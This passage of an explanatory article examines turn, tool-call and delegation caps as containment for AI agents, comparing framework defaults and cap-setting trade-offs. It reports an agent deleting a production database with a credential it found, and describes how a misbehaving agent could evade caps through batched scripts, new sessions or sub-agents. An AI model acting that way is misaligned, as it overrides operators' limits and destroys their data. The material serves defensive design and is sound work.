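# Limits on tool calls, handoffs and delegation as containment for AI agents

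## What counting limits are and what they are meant to stop

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Agents write and test code, search the web and answer customers, and some start other agents to share the work. Developers often cap how many passes an agent makes through its loop, how many actions it takes, how often agents pass control to one another, and how many new agents one agent can start. These caps keep costs down, and developers also use them for containment, which means restricting the damage an agent can do when it goes wrong. Whether a cap limits the damage depends on what has gone wrong and on what the software counts.

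### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines it as everything in an agent except the model. The harness sends text to the model, executes the actions the model requests and enforces any limits the developer has set. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists control mechanisms, including limits, as one of four parts a system must have to qualify as a harness.

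Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a login module whose tests fail. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, walks through such a case in the documentation for its agent toolkit. With one step added at the start, it goes like this:

1. The model asks for a list of the project's files, and the harness returns it.
2. The model asks the harness to run the tests. Three fail.
3. The model asks for two files, the login code and its tests, and reads both.
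4. The model asks for an edit to the code and then for a second run of the tests. All of them pass.
5. The model writes a short report and asks for nothing more. The harness treats the absence of a request as the signal to stop.

A tool call is a single request from the model to the harness, and the repair used six of them. A turn is one numbered pass, made up of one model response and the tool calls it contains, and the repair used five. A run is the whole execution, from start to stop.

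The difference between turns and tool calls matters when someone sets a cap. A cap of three turns would end this run after the agent had read the files but before it changed anything. A cap of four would allow the repair, but Anthropic counts the closing message as a turn, so the developer would get an error instead of the report. A cap of five turns would not stop the model from requesting forty files at once in the third turn.

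Companies use different terms, which makes caps hard to compare. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent Codex and uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's final answer, which could include hundreds of tool calls. The whole login repair is one turn under this definition.

The model has no memory between turns, so the harness appends each result to the text so far and sends it all back. The text grows during the run, and its maximum length is the context window, which is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model can handle in one call, input and output together. As the text approaches that maximum, the harness replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. This is a good reason to put a limit in the harness. The summary can leave out a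 prompt instruction to make no more than twenty tool calls, and the model may ignore the instruction even while it is there.

Harnesses also store conversations or workspaces as sessions, which a developer can reopen later with the earlier files, results and actions restored. One session can therefore hold many runs, so a counter that resets with each run does not show the agent's total activity in the session.

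### Handoffs, delegation and sub-agents

In a handoff, one agent transfers control to another. An airline's reception agent, for example, might pass a customer to a refunds agent, which then finishes the conversation. In delegation, an agent gives part of its task to another agent but stays in charge and waits for the result. An agent that another agent has started is called a sub-agent.

OpenAI's *Subagents*, a documentation page for Codex, describes a main agent that starts three sub-agents to review some code, one for security risks, one for gaps in the tests and one for maintainability, and then combines their findings. The number of sub-agents that one agent starts is its fan-out, here three. Delegation depth is the number of delegations between the first agent and a given sub-agent. The three reviewers are at depth one, and a helper that the security reviewer started would be at depth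 two. Delegation keeps test logs and exploratory notes out of the main agent's context window, since sub-agents return only summaries. But it uses more tokens in total, because every sub-agent does its own model and tool work.

This arrangement complicates counting because the main agent may start a sub-agent with a single tool call. In the design that *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) sets out, each sub-agent is a full harness with the same tools as its parent and the same ability to start more, so one call in the parent's count can represent a whole tree of sub-agents and their tool calls. The information needed for a better count exists. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, places stopping criteria, delegation and handoffs together in one part of the harness, the control loop. The software that starts sub-agents is also well placed to count them.

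### Counting limits and other controls

A counting limit is a rule by which the harness stops or blocks an agent once a count of events reaches a set number, whatever the events were. Every counter has a scope, the unit over which it adds up before it resets: a turn, a run, a session, an account or an organization. If an agent and all its descendants draw on one allowance, they have a shared budget. Most limits also allow some overshoot, which is activity between reaching the limit and stopping, for instance because sub-agents are already at work.

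Developers combine counting limits with several other controls. The example rules below are for the login repair.

| Control | What it examines | Example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Counting limit | How many events have happened | At most 20 tool calls in this run |
| Permission | Which acts the agent may perform | Edit files in the project, but send no email |
| Rate limit | How many events happen per unit of time | At most 10 tool calls a minute |
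| Spending cap | How much money or how many tokens the agent has used | Stop at $2 |
| Monitor | What an act contains or is for | A second model reads each command and blocks any that does not serve the repair |

A permission blocks one kind of action but leaves the agent's loop running. According to Anthropic, when the harness refuses a tool call, Claude receives the refusal as the call's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed. A turn cap works well alongside permissions because it ends the loop, which limits how long the agent can keep looking for a way around a refusal.

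The distinction between a count and a rate is less sharp than the table suggests. LiteLLM, a gateway that developers use to route requests to models, can cap the number of model calls in a session. By default, the counter expires after an hour, according to LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*. The count restarts from zero if the session sits idle for long enough, so the cap is partly a limit on speed, although it looks like a lifetime total.

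Unlike a counting limit, a monitor assesses the tool call itself, so it can allow a hundred legitimate calls and still block the first bad one. *AgentSys* (2026) describes a harness in which worker agents read material from untrusted sources. When a worker requests a further tool call that could change something, a separate language model checks whether the call fits the task before the harness executes it.

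A counting limit doesn't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, which is why people call it crude. An agent can use six tool calls to repair a login module or to find a file of passwords and post it on a public website. A high count doesn't show that anything is wrong, either. *LACUNA* (2026), which presents a programming system where agents call further agents, acknowledges that an observer may be unable to tell a task that really needs many nested calls from a bug that makes the calls go on forever. The system's runtime still offers a configurable cap on depth.

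A counting limit is crude, but because it only compares two integers, it avoids the errors of a monitor built on a language model, which can misread a command or be misled by a plausible justification. This holds only if the agent cannot edit the counter or restart the program that keeps it.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of limiting an AI system from outside predates current AI agents. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses "capability control", which means avoiding bad outcomes by limiting what an AI can do. One method is the tripwire. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, developers secretly test the system's behavior, abilities or content and switch it off if a result crosses a preset threshold. A turn cap resembles a very simple tripwire on behavior, though it is usually not secret. The summary adds that tripwires and similar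 methods seem to stall a dangerous system without giving anyone a way to use it safely, and this reservation also applies to caps.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each performing tasks "bounded in scope and duration". The argument was economic: competitive systems have to deliver results in limited time and with limited resources. A system doing such tasks would gain nothing from long-range aims like preserving itself or accumulating resources, and the pressure to be efficient would tend to remove those aims. The argument concerns how bounds shape a system during development, though it is sometimes read as a case for caps. A turn cap stops a finished system, whose training may or may not have removed such aims.

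Iteration caps began as a small software fix. LangChain, an early and popular framework for building agents, originally ran an agent's loop until the model decided to finish. LangChain's *add logic for agent stopping*, a code change merged on December 29, 2022, made the loop check a counter before each pass. The cap was off unless the developer set it, but later versions of LangChain supply a default. According to the accompanying notebook, the cap is meant to make sure that agents "do not go haywire and take too many steps". The notebook demonstrates this with a hostile prompt that orders the agent to use a nonexistent tool called Jester and warns that anybody who denies the tool exists is lying. With a cap of two, the agent tries Jester twice, gets an error message both times, and stops. One test in the same change uses a scripted stand-in for a model whose first line is "I'm turning evil",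 but the harness never receives that line because the test sets the cap to zero.

In April 2023, LangChain added a time limit alongside its iteration limit because, according to the proposal for the change, iterations vary a good deal in how long they take.

### Three cases

The situations called "haywire" have little in common except that an agent is doing something its operators do not want, so a cap that works well in one may be nearly useless in another.

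The simplest problem that counting limits are meant to stop is the runaway, an agent that keeps acting far beyond what its task needs, with no attacker and no intent to evade anything. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches the source code of agent projects for loops that can repeat costly steps without an effective bound. They confirmed 68 such faults in 47 of the 6,549 public projects they searched. One was in an assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty answer, the code added a request for a real one and called the model again, with no cap on retries. Under one percent of projects had a confirmed fault, but this is a minimum, because a comparison with other methods found seven faults that the program had missed. The figure also doesn't measure how often agents actually run away, only how many projects have code that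 could let them.

Delegation can also cause a runaway. *LCM* (2026), a paper on managing what agents keep in their context windows, describes an agent that passes its entire task to a sub-agent with an identical prompt. The sub-agent does the same, and the chain grows without any agent doing any work. Neither kind of runaway adapts to a cap, so a cap that covers the repeating path will stop it. It is difficult to make sure the cap covers that path. Hou and colleagues note that a turn cap on an inner agent does not limit an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent.

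In the next case, an outside attacker steers the agent. Agents read web pages, documents and support tickets written by strangers, and text in them can redirect the model. Hou and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot touch the code but can word a request or document so that the agent keeps calling tools, retrying or starting sub-agents, which runs up a bill or ties up a service. A cap helps here for the same reason it helps with Jester. But an attacker who wants one confidential file may need only one or two tool calls, and a cap that low would make the agent useless, so permissions and monitors have to stop this kind of attack.

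Finally, an agent may itself pursue something its operators forbid. Training may have given it an aim that nobody intended, or it may take a prohibited shortcut to a permitted goal. Such an agent can plan around the limit by putting fifty commands into one script and running it with a single tool call, continuing in a new session, or giving the work to sub-agents that have their own counters.

This third case bears most directly on catastrophic risk, meaning harm to whole societies. A runaway mostly wastes money and computing capacity. In the same hours, an agent working against its operators could copy data, gain access to other systems or weaken the controls on itself, and agents now work for days at a stretch and in large numbers. A cap high enough for several days of legitimate work also allows several days of harmful work, and a cap on each agent does little to limit a thousand of them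 together. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* that most current controls assume AI systems that are short-lived, narrow in scope or under human supervision. They list collusion between agents and evasion of oversight among the risks that older safety frameworks do not adequately capture. These are judgments rather than measurements, but a turn cap that resets with every run fits their description of current controls.

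## Limits on turns and tool calls within one run

The most common counting limit is a cap on turns. It is easy to build because the agent's loop returns to the same point before every model call, and the harness can check a counter there:

```
turns = 0
repeat:
    if turns >= max_turns:
        return "limit reached", history
    response = call_model(history)
    turns = turns + 1
    add response to history
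    if response contains no tool calls:
        return "finished", response
    for each call in response:
        result = execute(call)
        add result to history
```

Nothing checks the counter inside the last three lines, so once a response contains tool calls, the harness executes all of them.

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services, follows this pattern and checks its limits at the start of each pass. LangChain instead offers an add-on that counts individual tool calls and can block one before it runs. LiteLLM keeps its count in the gateway between the agent and the model. Past the cap, the gateway refuses model calls with the standard web error for too many requests. Keeping the count in the gateway helps with containment because an agent that edited its own harness would not gain access to the counter by doing so.

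Even a small change in which turns count changes how much a cap allows. An earlier version of Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* said that the cap counted only turns with tool calls. Anthropic now tells developers to allow one more turn for the closing message. With a cap of four, the login repair ends in an error under the current rule but would have ended with a report under the old one.

### What the caller receives

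When an agent reaches its cap, the program that started it may get an error, a partial result or a state from which the agent can continue. What it gets matters for containment because it affects how easily somebody can find out what the agent did and how easily the agent can carry on.

OpenAI's *Running agents* documents a toolkit whose harness raises a MaxTurnsExceeded error when a run exceeds its turn limit. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports that the agent had apparently completed some work, but that neither its output nor the last tool result could be retrieved afterward. The user caught the error and retried, but got the same error. The toolkit lets developers supply a handler that returns a message of their choice instead, for example that the agent could not finish within the turn limit.

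CrewAI's *Agents*, the documentation of a framework for teams of agents, describes a softer cap on turns, at which the agent must give its best answer. This is convenient for a research summary, but the answer may look finished, leaving the caller with no sign that the agent ran out of turns.

Strands returns a stop reason that names the limit and a conversation history that the caller can use to start the agent again. Anthropic's toolkit returns a result marked as an error, which has no final text but includes the cost, the number of turns and a session ID for resuming the work. LangGraph, LangChain's library for agents with more complicated control flow, raises an error, but a developer can have it save the agent's state after every step. The caller can then read the saved messages or continue from the last step with a higher limit.

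Resumable state helps with investigating a runaway agent because a person can read the history before deciding whether the agent should continue. That benefit is lost if software decides automatically. Guild, a platform for running agents, ends any turn that lasts more than an hour, where a "turn" is a whole exchange with an agent rather than one pass of the loop. The agent that made the request receives a timeout notice with a session ID and resumes the session by sending another message. The limit serves its purpose of keeping a stuck command from blocking a session forever, but it lets the work continue without requiring anyone to review what happened.

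OpenAI's current guide treats reaching a turn limit as a failure, like a tool error, but treats a request for human approval as a pause, after which the same run should resume. This distinction seems sensible for containment.

None of these endings undoes the changes the agent has already made. If the cap stops the login repair after the edit but before the second test run, the project is left with an untested change to its login code.

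### Default settings

The table compares six frameworks. It gives the cap that applies when a developer sets none.

| Framework | Default cap | What it counts | At the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 | Turns | Error, or the developer's own message |
| Claude Agent SDK (Anthropic) | None | Turns | Error result with a session ID |
| LangGraph (LangChain) | 25 | Super-steps | Error; the caller can resume if the developer has saved the state |
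| Agent Development Kit (Google) | 500 | Model calls | Error |
| CrewAI | 20 | Iterations | The agent gives its best answer |
| Strands Agents | None | Turns | Stop reason and reusable history |

Defaults change between releases, so these numbers are worth checking against the installed version. OpenAI's 10 comes from a copy of the version 0.6.0 documentation on Tessl, a third-party site. LangGraph's 25 appears in LangChain's *recursion_limit* and *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, the second of which calls it the LangGraph default. Google's figure comes from its *Runtime Configuration*, which says developers can remove the cap by setting it to zero, though Google recommends against this in production.

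Two of the six frameworks have no cap unless a developer sets one. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks but warns that an agent can run long on an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase". It recommends a spending budget for agents in production. Without a default cap, this form of containment depends on each developer remembering to add one.

The limits are also in different units. LangGraph represents an agent as a graph of functions and counts super-steps. LangChain defines a super-step as a single iteration over the graph, so functions that run in parallel share one. A model call takes one super-step and the round of tool calls after it takes another. LangGraph's limit of 25 therefore allows about 12 model calls, which is close to OpenAI's 10, while Google's limit of 500 allows 500 model calls.

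The super-step count can confuse developers. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi reported that a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had succeeded under a limit of 50, and asked how 77 events could fit. A reply explained that the 60 tool calls had happened in about 16 rounds of parallel calls, so the run had used only 33 to 35 super-steps.

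The reply also gave a formula for how many model calls fit under the limit. It depends partly on hooks, which are pieces of the developer's own code that run at set points in the loop. Some kinds of hook take up a super-step each time they run:

model calls ≤ (limit − hooks run once per run) / (hooks run on every turn + 2)

With a limit of 50 and no such hooks, the agent gets 25 model calls. If the developer adds one hook at the start of the run and one before each model call, the agent gets only 16 under the same limit. A developer who adds logging or a safety check as a hook also reduces the number of model calls, perhaps without noticing. If someone raises the limit to compensate and later removes the hook, the agent may have more turns than anyone intended.

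### How much work fits under a turn cap

A turn cap limits how many times the model can choose what to do next, but not how much it can do each time. The documentation for *maxIterations*, a setting in TanStack's open-source libraries for web developers, warns that the cap counts model turns and that one turn "can still emit many parallel tool calls".

Suppose an agent is on its last permitted turn and the model's response contains eight calls that each send an email. The harness sends all eight emails because it doesn't check the turn count again until the tools have finished. This is how overshoot arises within a run. Anthropic's harness can run read-only tools at the same time and runs tools that modify files in sequence, but all the calls in one response count as one turn in either case.

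Letting requested calls finish prevents a conversation from containing a tool call with no result. Such a conversation is malformed, and the caller may be unable to continue it. But the harness can avoid this without executing the calls. When LangChain's add-on ends a run at its limit, it gives each skipped call a message explaining why the call did not run. When a person or a timer cancels a Strands agent just before its tools run, Strands inserts an error as the result of each skipped call. Harnesses therefore don't have to let every requested call finish, and doing so is a poor choice when the calls have serious effects.

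A single tool call can also do a lot of work. Anthropic's toolkit includes a tool that runs shell commands and scripts. Whether the model uses it to delete one file or to run a short loop that deletes every file in a folder, the harness counts one tool call. Google's experimental Compositional Function Calling feature lets the model combine and execute function calls dynamically, but the cap of 150 in Google's example of the feature still counts only model calls.

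Putting these together gives an upper bound on what an agent can do in one run:

operations ≤ turns × tool calls per turn × operations per tool call

A cap on turns does not limit the number of operations an agent can perform unless something else limits the tool calls per turn and the operations per call. An operation here is a single act with its own effect, such as deleting a file or sending a message. If a cap allows 25 turns, the model makes eight tool calls per turn, and each call runs a script with 1,000 operations, the agent can perform 25 × 8 × 1,000 = 200,000 operations. A 25-step limit in LangGraph would allow about half as many, because a model call and its tools take two steps. The eight and the 1,000 are illustrative, and most runs have far lower numbers.

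A cap of 25 turns stops an ordinary runaway, such as an agent that keeps retrying a failed call, after roughly 25 small mistakes, because such an agent typically does little work per turn. The cap is much less effective when an attacker or the model itself is trying to get a lot done, because it is easy to pack many actions into one script. Competent programmers also do this, so a large script is weak evidence of bad intent.

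### Counting tool calls

A cap on tool calls replaces the first two factors with one number. If an agent is limited to 60 tool calls per run, the bound in the example falls from 200,000 to 60,000, whether the model requests the calls one at a time or ten at a time. TanStack recommends that developers who need a tool-call budget check it before each tool call.

LangChain's add-on lets a developer cap calls to all tools together or to one named tool, and choose what happens at the limit. Suppose the cap is 20, the agent has made 18 calls, and the model asks for five at once. Under the default setting, the harness runs two, blocks three with error messages, and lets the model continue. Under the setting that ends the run, it executes none of the five, so the agent stops at 18. A third setting raises an error.

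The default is the weakest of the three for containment. Like a refused permission, it leaves the loop running, so a confused model can keep requesting blocked calls and using up tokens. A cap on turns or model calls has to end the run. LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* counts model calls separately and ends the run by default. It also avoids the problem with super-steps, since hooks don't add to the count. The forum reply recommends using both counters and setting LangGraph's own limit well above them to catch endless loops caused by bugs.

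Caps on individual tools are more useful than an overall cap when tools differ in how much harm they can do. A support agent might look up fifty records for a difficult case but should rarely issue more than one refund. A cap of one on the refund tool limits the damage from a hijacked agent without interfering with the lookups. The protection fails if the agent can issue refunds another way, such as by running a script on a machine that has access to the payment system.

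### Repeated calls

Another approach is to look for signs of a loop. Narrative, a data company that caps its agents' turns, advises developers to check for repeated calls to the same tool when an agent reaches the cap. A harness can automate this check by recording each call's tool name and arguments and stopping the agent when the same combination has appeared a set number of times. This can stop a simple loop after three or four turns instead of at a cap of 25.

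The method reduces none of the three factors in the bound. It shortens runs that repeat exactly the same calls, but an agent that changes one word in each search will get past it. It can also interrupt legitimate work. The login repair runs the same test command twice, and an agent waiting for a long computation may check its status twenty times with identical calls.

TanStack has a related feature that stores the results of successful tool calls. If the model repeats a call within a set period, 60 seconds in the example, it gets the stored result and the tool does not run again. This prevents repeated side effects, such as a second identical payment, but does not end the loop. A runaway loop can still run the tool repeatedly if the call keeps failing, because the feature never stores errors. Identical calls in the same turn also all run, because they run simultaneously, before any result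 has been stored.

Developers must choose which tools to include. If the login repair stored the result of its test command, running the command again could return the three failures from before the edit, and the agent would conclude that its fix had failed.

### Time and tokens

A time limit applies to everything the agent does, including work inside a single tool call, but only if the harness can interrupt that work. Guild's one-hour limit terminates the command in progress. The forum reply to nirgi shows a 30-second deadline that the harness checks only before each model call, so it won't stop a script that starts at second 29. In Strands, a developer can set a timer that cancels the agent. For most tools in the Python version, though, the harness detects the cancellation only after the tool has finished. In the TypeScript version, a running tool stops early only if its author wrote it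 to respond to the cancellation signal. For tools on remote servers, the Python version sends a cancellation request and stops the agent locally, but the server may continue running the tool.

OpenAI's toolkit also lets developers set a time limit on individual tool calls. This is the more direct way to reduce the third factor, operations per call, although a program running 100 operations a second can still perform 360,000 in an hour, more than the 200,000 in the earlier example. Time limits work best against calls that are slow or stuck.

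Token caps limit how much text the model reads and writes. Strands has one cap on output tokens and another on input and output tokens combined. The combined count grows faster than the number of turns because every model call includes the text of all earlier turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the text, ten turns use about 55,000 tokens. A cap on total tokens therefore restricts long runs most.

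An output cap also limits the number of tool calls indirectly, since the model has to write each one. If a call takes at least 40 tokens, a cap of 2,000 leaves room for about 50. Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent* describes both caps as soft, because the harness checks them only between turns and one long response can exceed them. Caps on spending have a similar delay. Neither cap does much to limit scripts, because a loop that deletes a thousand files may take few tokens to write.

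### Counting inside programs

Operations inside a single tool call are the hardest to count, because the harness has access only to the request and the result. Guild does count some steps inside running code, and it stops an agent's program that executes 10,000 of them without pausing to wait for anything. This limit is meant to catch programming errors such as endless loops, and it has two large exceptions. A loop that waits for a network reply on each pass does not trigger it, because the count covers only uninterrupted steps. Guild also advises developers to move heavy computation into helper functions, which run "off the meter entirely". These exceptions make sense for catching crashes, but they mean that the limit does little to restrict how many messages or network requests a program can send.

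How well a developer can count these operations depends on how the script carries them out. If the script has to go back through the harness each time it uses a tool, the harness can count every use, and a cap on tool calls works as intended. If the script acts directly on the computer or the network, the system it acts on has to do the counting, as when an email server allows fifty messages a day. LiteLLM's gateway does this for model calls. If a script calls a model 1,000 times, the harness counts one tool call, but if the requests pass through the gateway under the same session, the gateway counts each one and can refuse further requests once the session reaches its cap.

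## Choosing the number

A cap on run length judges a run only by its length, so it can make two kinds of error. A false stop ends a long run that was doing legitimate work. Missed harm is damage an agent does before it reaches the limit. Raising the cap reduces false stops but lets a misbehaving agent do more before it is stopped, and lowering the cap does the reverse.

Suppose a company runs agents 10,000 times a day, and 1% of those runs legitimately need more than 200 tool calls. A cap of 200 causes 100 false stops a day and still misses any harm done within the first 200 calls. Suppose also that the day's runs include five runaways, which would continue indefinitely, and five agents that an attacker has hijacked, each of which posts a confidential file by its tenth call. With made-up but plausible numbers for the other caps, the results look like this:

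| Cap on tool calls | False stops | Runaways stopped | Hijacked agents stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,000 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 200 | 100 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

All three caps stop the runaways, but none stops the hijacked agents in time, so the choice is mostly about cost. Raising the cap from 200 calls to 1,000 allows the five runaways up to 4,000 more calls in total and avoids 90 false stops. At two cents a call, the extra calls cost at most $80, so the higher cap is cheaper if a false stop costs the company more than about 89 cents. A few minutes of an employee's time costs more than that. The answer changes if each extra call can do damage, as when a runaway keeps emailing customers.

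At a cap of 200, 100 of the 105 stopped runs are legitimate. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 95% of cases may start approving extensions without reading the history, which would weaken the cap even against runaway runs.

A run's length predicts its cost well. In *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the size of tool results accounted for 4%. A turn cap is therefore a reasonable way to control spending. There seems to be no comparable figure for harm, and some of the worst accidents have been very short.

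### Harm done in one call

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had been working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* quotes the founder, Jeremy Crane, who wrote that a single request to the hosting company Railway deleted the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

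According to a third-party copy of The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realized the token allowed this. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The Verge item adds that the company eventually recovered the data, and warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account.

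The agent must have made other calls first, to find the mismatch and the token, but there is no reason to think the run was unusually long. A cap on the deletion command would have prevented the first deletion only if it had been set to zero, which amounts to denying the agent permission to delete. A token with fewer powers, a waiting period before deletions, or backups that the same request could not reach would each have reduced the damage, regardless of how many calls the agent made.

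A cap in the hundreds leaves plenty of room for a harmful tool call that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents, and Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Some of the calls may have come from tests, which Anthropic could not always distinguish from real deployments. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a run of 200 calls would include 1.6 of them on average. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, and most do no harm.

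### How long ordinary work is

To keep false stops rare, a developer needs to know how long legitimate runs are. Most public figures measure runs in time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median run (which Anthropic calls a turn) lasts about 45 seconds. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable in the months before the study, but the 99.9th rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before declining somewhat.

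One run in a thousand lasted at least 60 times as long as the median run. Caps take effect among these longest runs, so a cap can become outdated even though typical runs have not changed. A 25-minute limit would have stopped fewer than one run in a thousand in September and more than one in a thousand by January.

People are also giving agents larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined requests to OpenAI's Codex that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. Among people with individual accounts, the share who made at least one such request in a month rose from 2.1% to 25.6% in about half a year. A companion post by OpenAI, *How agents are transforming work*, puts the share with a request of more than one hour at 70.2% by May 2026. An automated classifier estimated how long the tasks would take a person. An agent may need far less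 time, so the figures show that tasks are growing but not how long agents run.

Many runs also happen at once, so a cap on each run doesn't limit the total time a user's agents run. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents working simultaneously at some point. Outside the company, about a third of users ever had more than one at a time. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours in a day, but employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours by running several in parallel.

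OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, agents in the company's research organization worked fewer total hours than people did. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. If OpenAI had set a limit on total agent hours in May, even with a comfortable margin, it could easily have been too tight by August.

The same post reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. This suggests that pausing a long run for review may be less disruptive than it seems, because somebody often has to step in anyway. Users of Claude Code already stop runs partly because of their length. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic found that 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. These users knew what they had asked for, which a cap doesn't take into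 account.

None of these sources gives the number of tool calls per run, which a developer needs to set a cap on calls. Anthropic can count calls from its customers' agents but cannot reliably link them into sessions. Developers have to get the distribution of calls per run from their own logs or from benchmarks, whose tasks may be shorter or tidier than real ones.

### What caps cost in finished work

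Benchmarks do show what happens to agents at different caps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave agents 1,266 difficult web-research questions from a test called BrowseComp. They capped the number of searches and the number of page visits, and ran the test with a larger and a smaller Google model. The agents almost never ran out of page visits, so the search cap was the one that mattered:

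| Cap on searches | Gemini 2.5 Pro: reached the cap | Gemini 2.5 Pro: correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash: reached the cap | Gemini 2.5 Flash: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.2% | 10.5% | 42.8% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 12.4% | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 0% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 10.0% |

On the same questions, a cap of 30 affected the smaller model more than four times as often as the larger one. A developer who switches to a cheaper model and keeps the old cap may therefore have many more runs stopped. But raising the smaller model's cap from 30 to 100 improved its score by only one point, so most of the runs that reached the lower cap would probably have failed anyway.

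Low caps hurt coding agents much more than search agents. Liu and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The agent solved 36.8% of them with a cap of 50 tool calls, 53.2% with 60 and 63.0% with 70. The average number of calls rose only from 46.0 to 53.6 between the lowest and highest caps. A cap of 50 was close to the length of an ordinary run, so a small increase let many more repairs finish. A half-finished repair usually fails its tests, while a search agent that runs out of calls can still guess an answer.

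*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured false stops almost directly. The researchers ran a coding agent on five software tasks with instructions of varying detail, at first with a limit of 60 turns. They repeated the 112 runs that the limit stopped, this time with a limit of 120, and 108 succeeded, so about 96% of the stops were unnecessary. The median run took between 12 and 38 turns, depending on the task and instructions, so a limit of 60 must have looked generous. It mainly affected runs with sparse instructions, which took more turns, so in practice the users who write the vaguest requests would see the most false stops.

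Limits on output can cause the same problem. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on 24 tasks such as booking travel, matching invoices and fixing code. In development, its limits on output tokens cut off successful work by models that reason at length before acting. The researchers raised both limits before the main test, to 16,384 tokens per model request and 98,304 per run. The higher limit still ended 23 of the 1,080 runs. They scored these runs on whatever the agent had done by then, so nobody knows how many would have succeeded with more room.

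Their time limit shows the opposite compromise. They based it on the slowest model and set it at 22,440 seconds, or more than six hours. The longest run they report took about 100 minutes, and the limit stopped nothing. A fair benchmark needs a limit this loose, but it would have given an agent that went wrong six hours to act.

### Fixed, task-specific and measured caps

The simplest policy is one fixed limit for all runs. It is easy to understand, and an attacker cannot change it by rewording a request. But it works poorly when tasks differ in length, because a limit that suits a long code migration is far too high for a customer lookup. Developers who set several fixed limits can also misjudge which ones agents will reach. *CodeClash* (2025), a coding competition between models, limited agents to 30 turns and one dollar per round. Some models frequently ran out of turns, but almost none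 reached the spending limit.

A cap for each type of task avoids some of this. A company might allow 15 calls for a refund request and 300 for a code migration. The harness then needs the task type before the run starts, and it should get it from the program that launches the agent. If the agent classifies its own task, text planted by an attacker could lead it to choose the type with the highest cap. Run length also depends on things other than task type, such as the harness. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in two coding-agent harnesses, and runs averaged 51 steps in one and 93 in the other.

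Developers can instead measure past runs and set the cap at a percentile. This makes the number of false stops predictable as long as the work stays the same. With 10,000 legitimate runs a day, a cap at the 99th percentile stops about 100 and a cap at the 99.9th stops about ten. If each stop takes five minutes to review, the first cap requires more than eight hours of staff time a day and the second less than one. A company can decide how many stops its staff have time to review and set the cap to match.

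If an earlier cap of 60 turns was in force, the logs record every run that would have gone longer as 60 turns, so the true 99th percentile is unknown. To measure it, a developer has to raise or remove the cap for a trial period, preferably where the agents can do little harm. If the cap updates automatically from recent logs, it will rise as agents gradually start doing more unnecessary work. It seems safer to have a person approve each increase, and to measure again whenever the model or the harness changes.

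A limit set at a low percentile of past run lengths causes many false stops. *EET* (2026) describes a method by Gao and Peng that first limits an agent to the 25th percentile and, if the agent has not finished, extends the limit once, to the 50th. Unless agents change their behavior, the final limit would stop half of all runs.

Yang and colleagues tested a rule that stops a coding agent based on evidence of finished work instead of the length of the run. The agent stops once its own tests have passed twice with no change to the code in between. In a repeat test on 386 new runs, the rule cut costs by 23%, and the share of solved tasks fell by about one percentage point, although the true drop could be more than two. The rule needs tests that the agent can pass, and with some models the tests hardly ever passed. It also doesn't stop an agent that never succeeds, which is the typical runaway,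 so a developer would still want a cap as a backup.

The extension in Gao and Peng's method is useful for containment if it depends on a check. A first limit near the 99th percentile could pause the run until a person or a monitor has looked at the history, and a second, much higher limit could end the run.

### Telling the agent its budget

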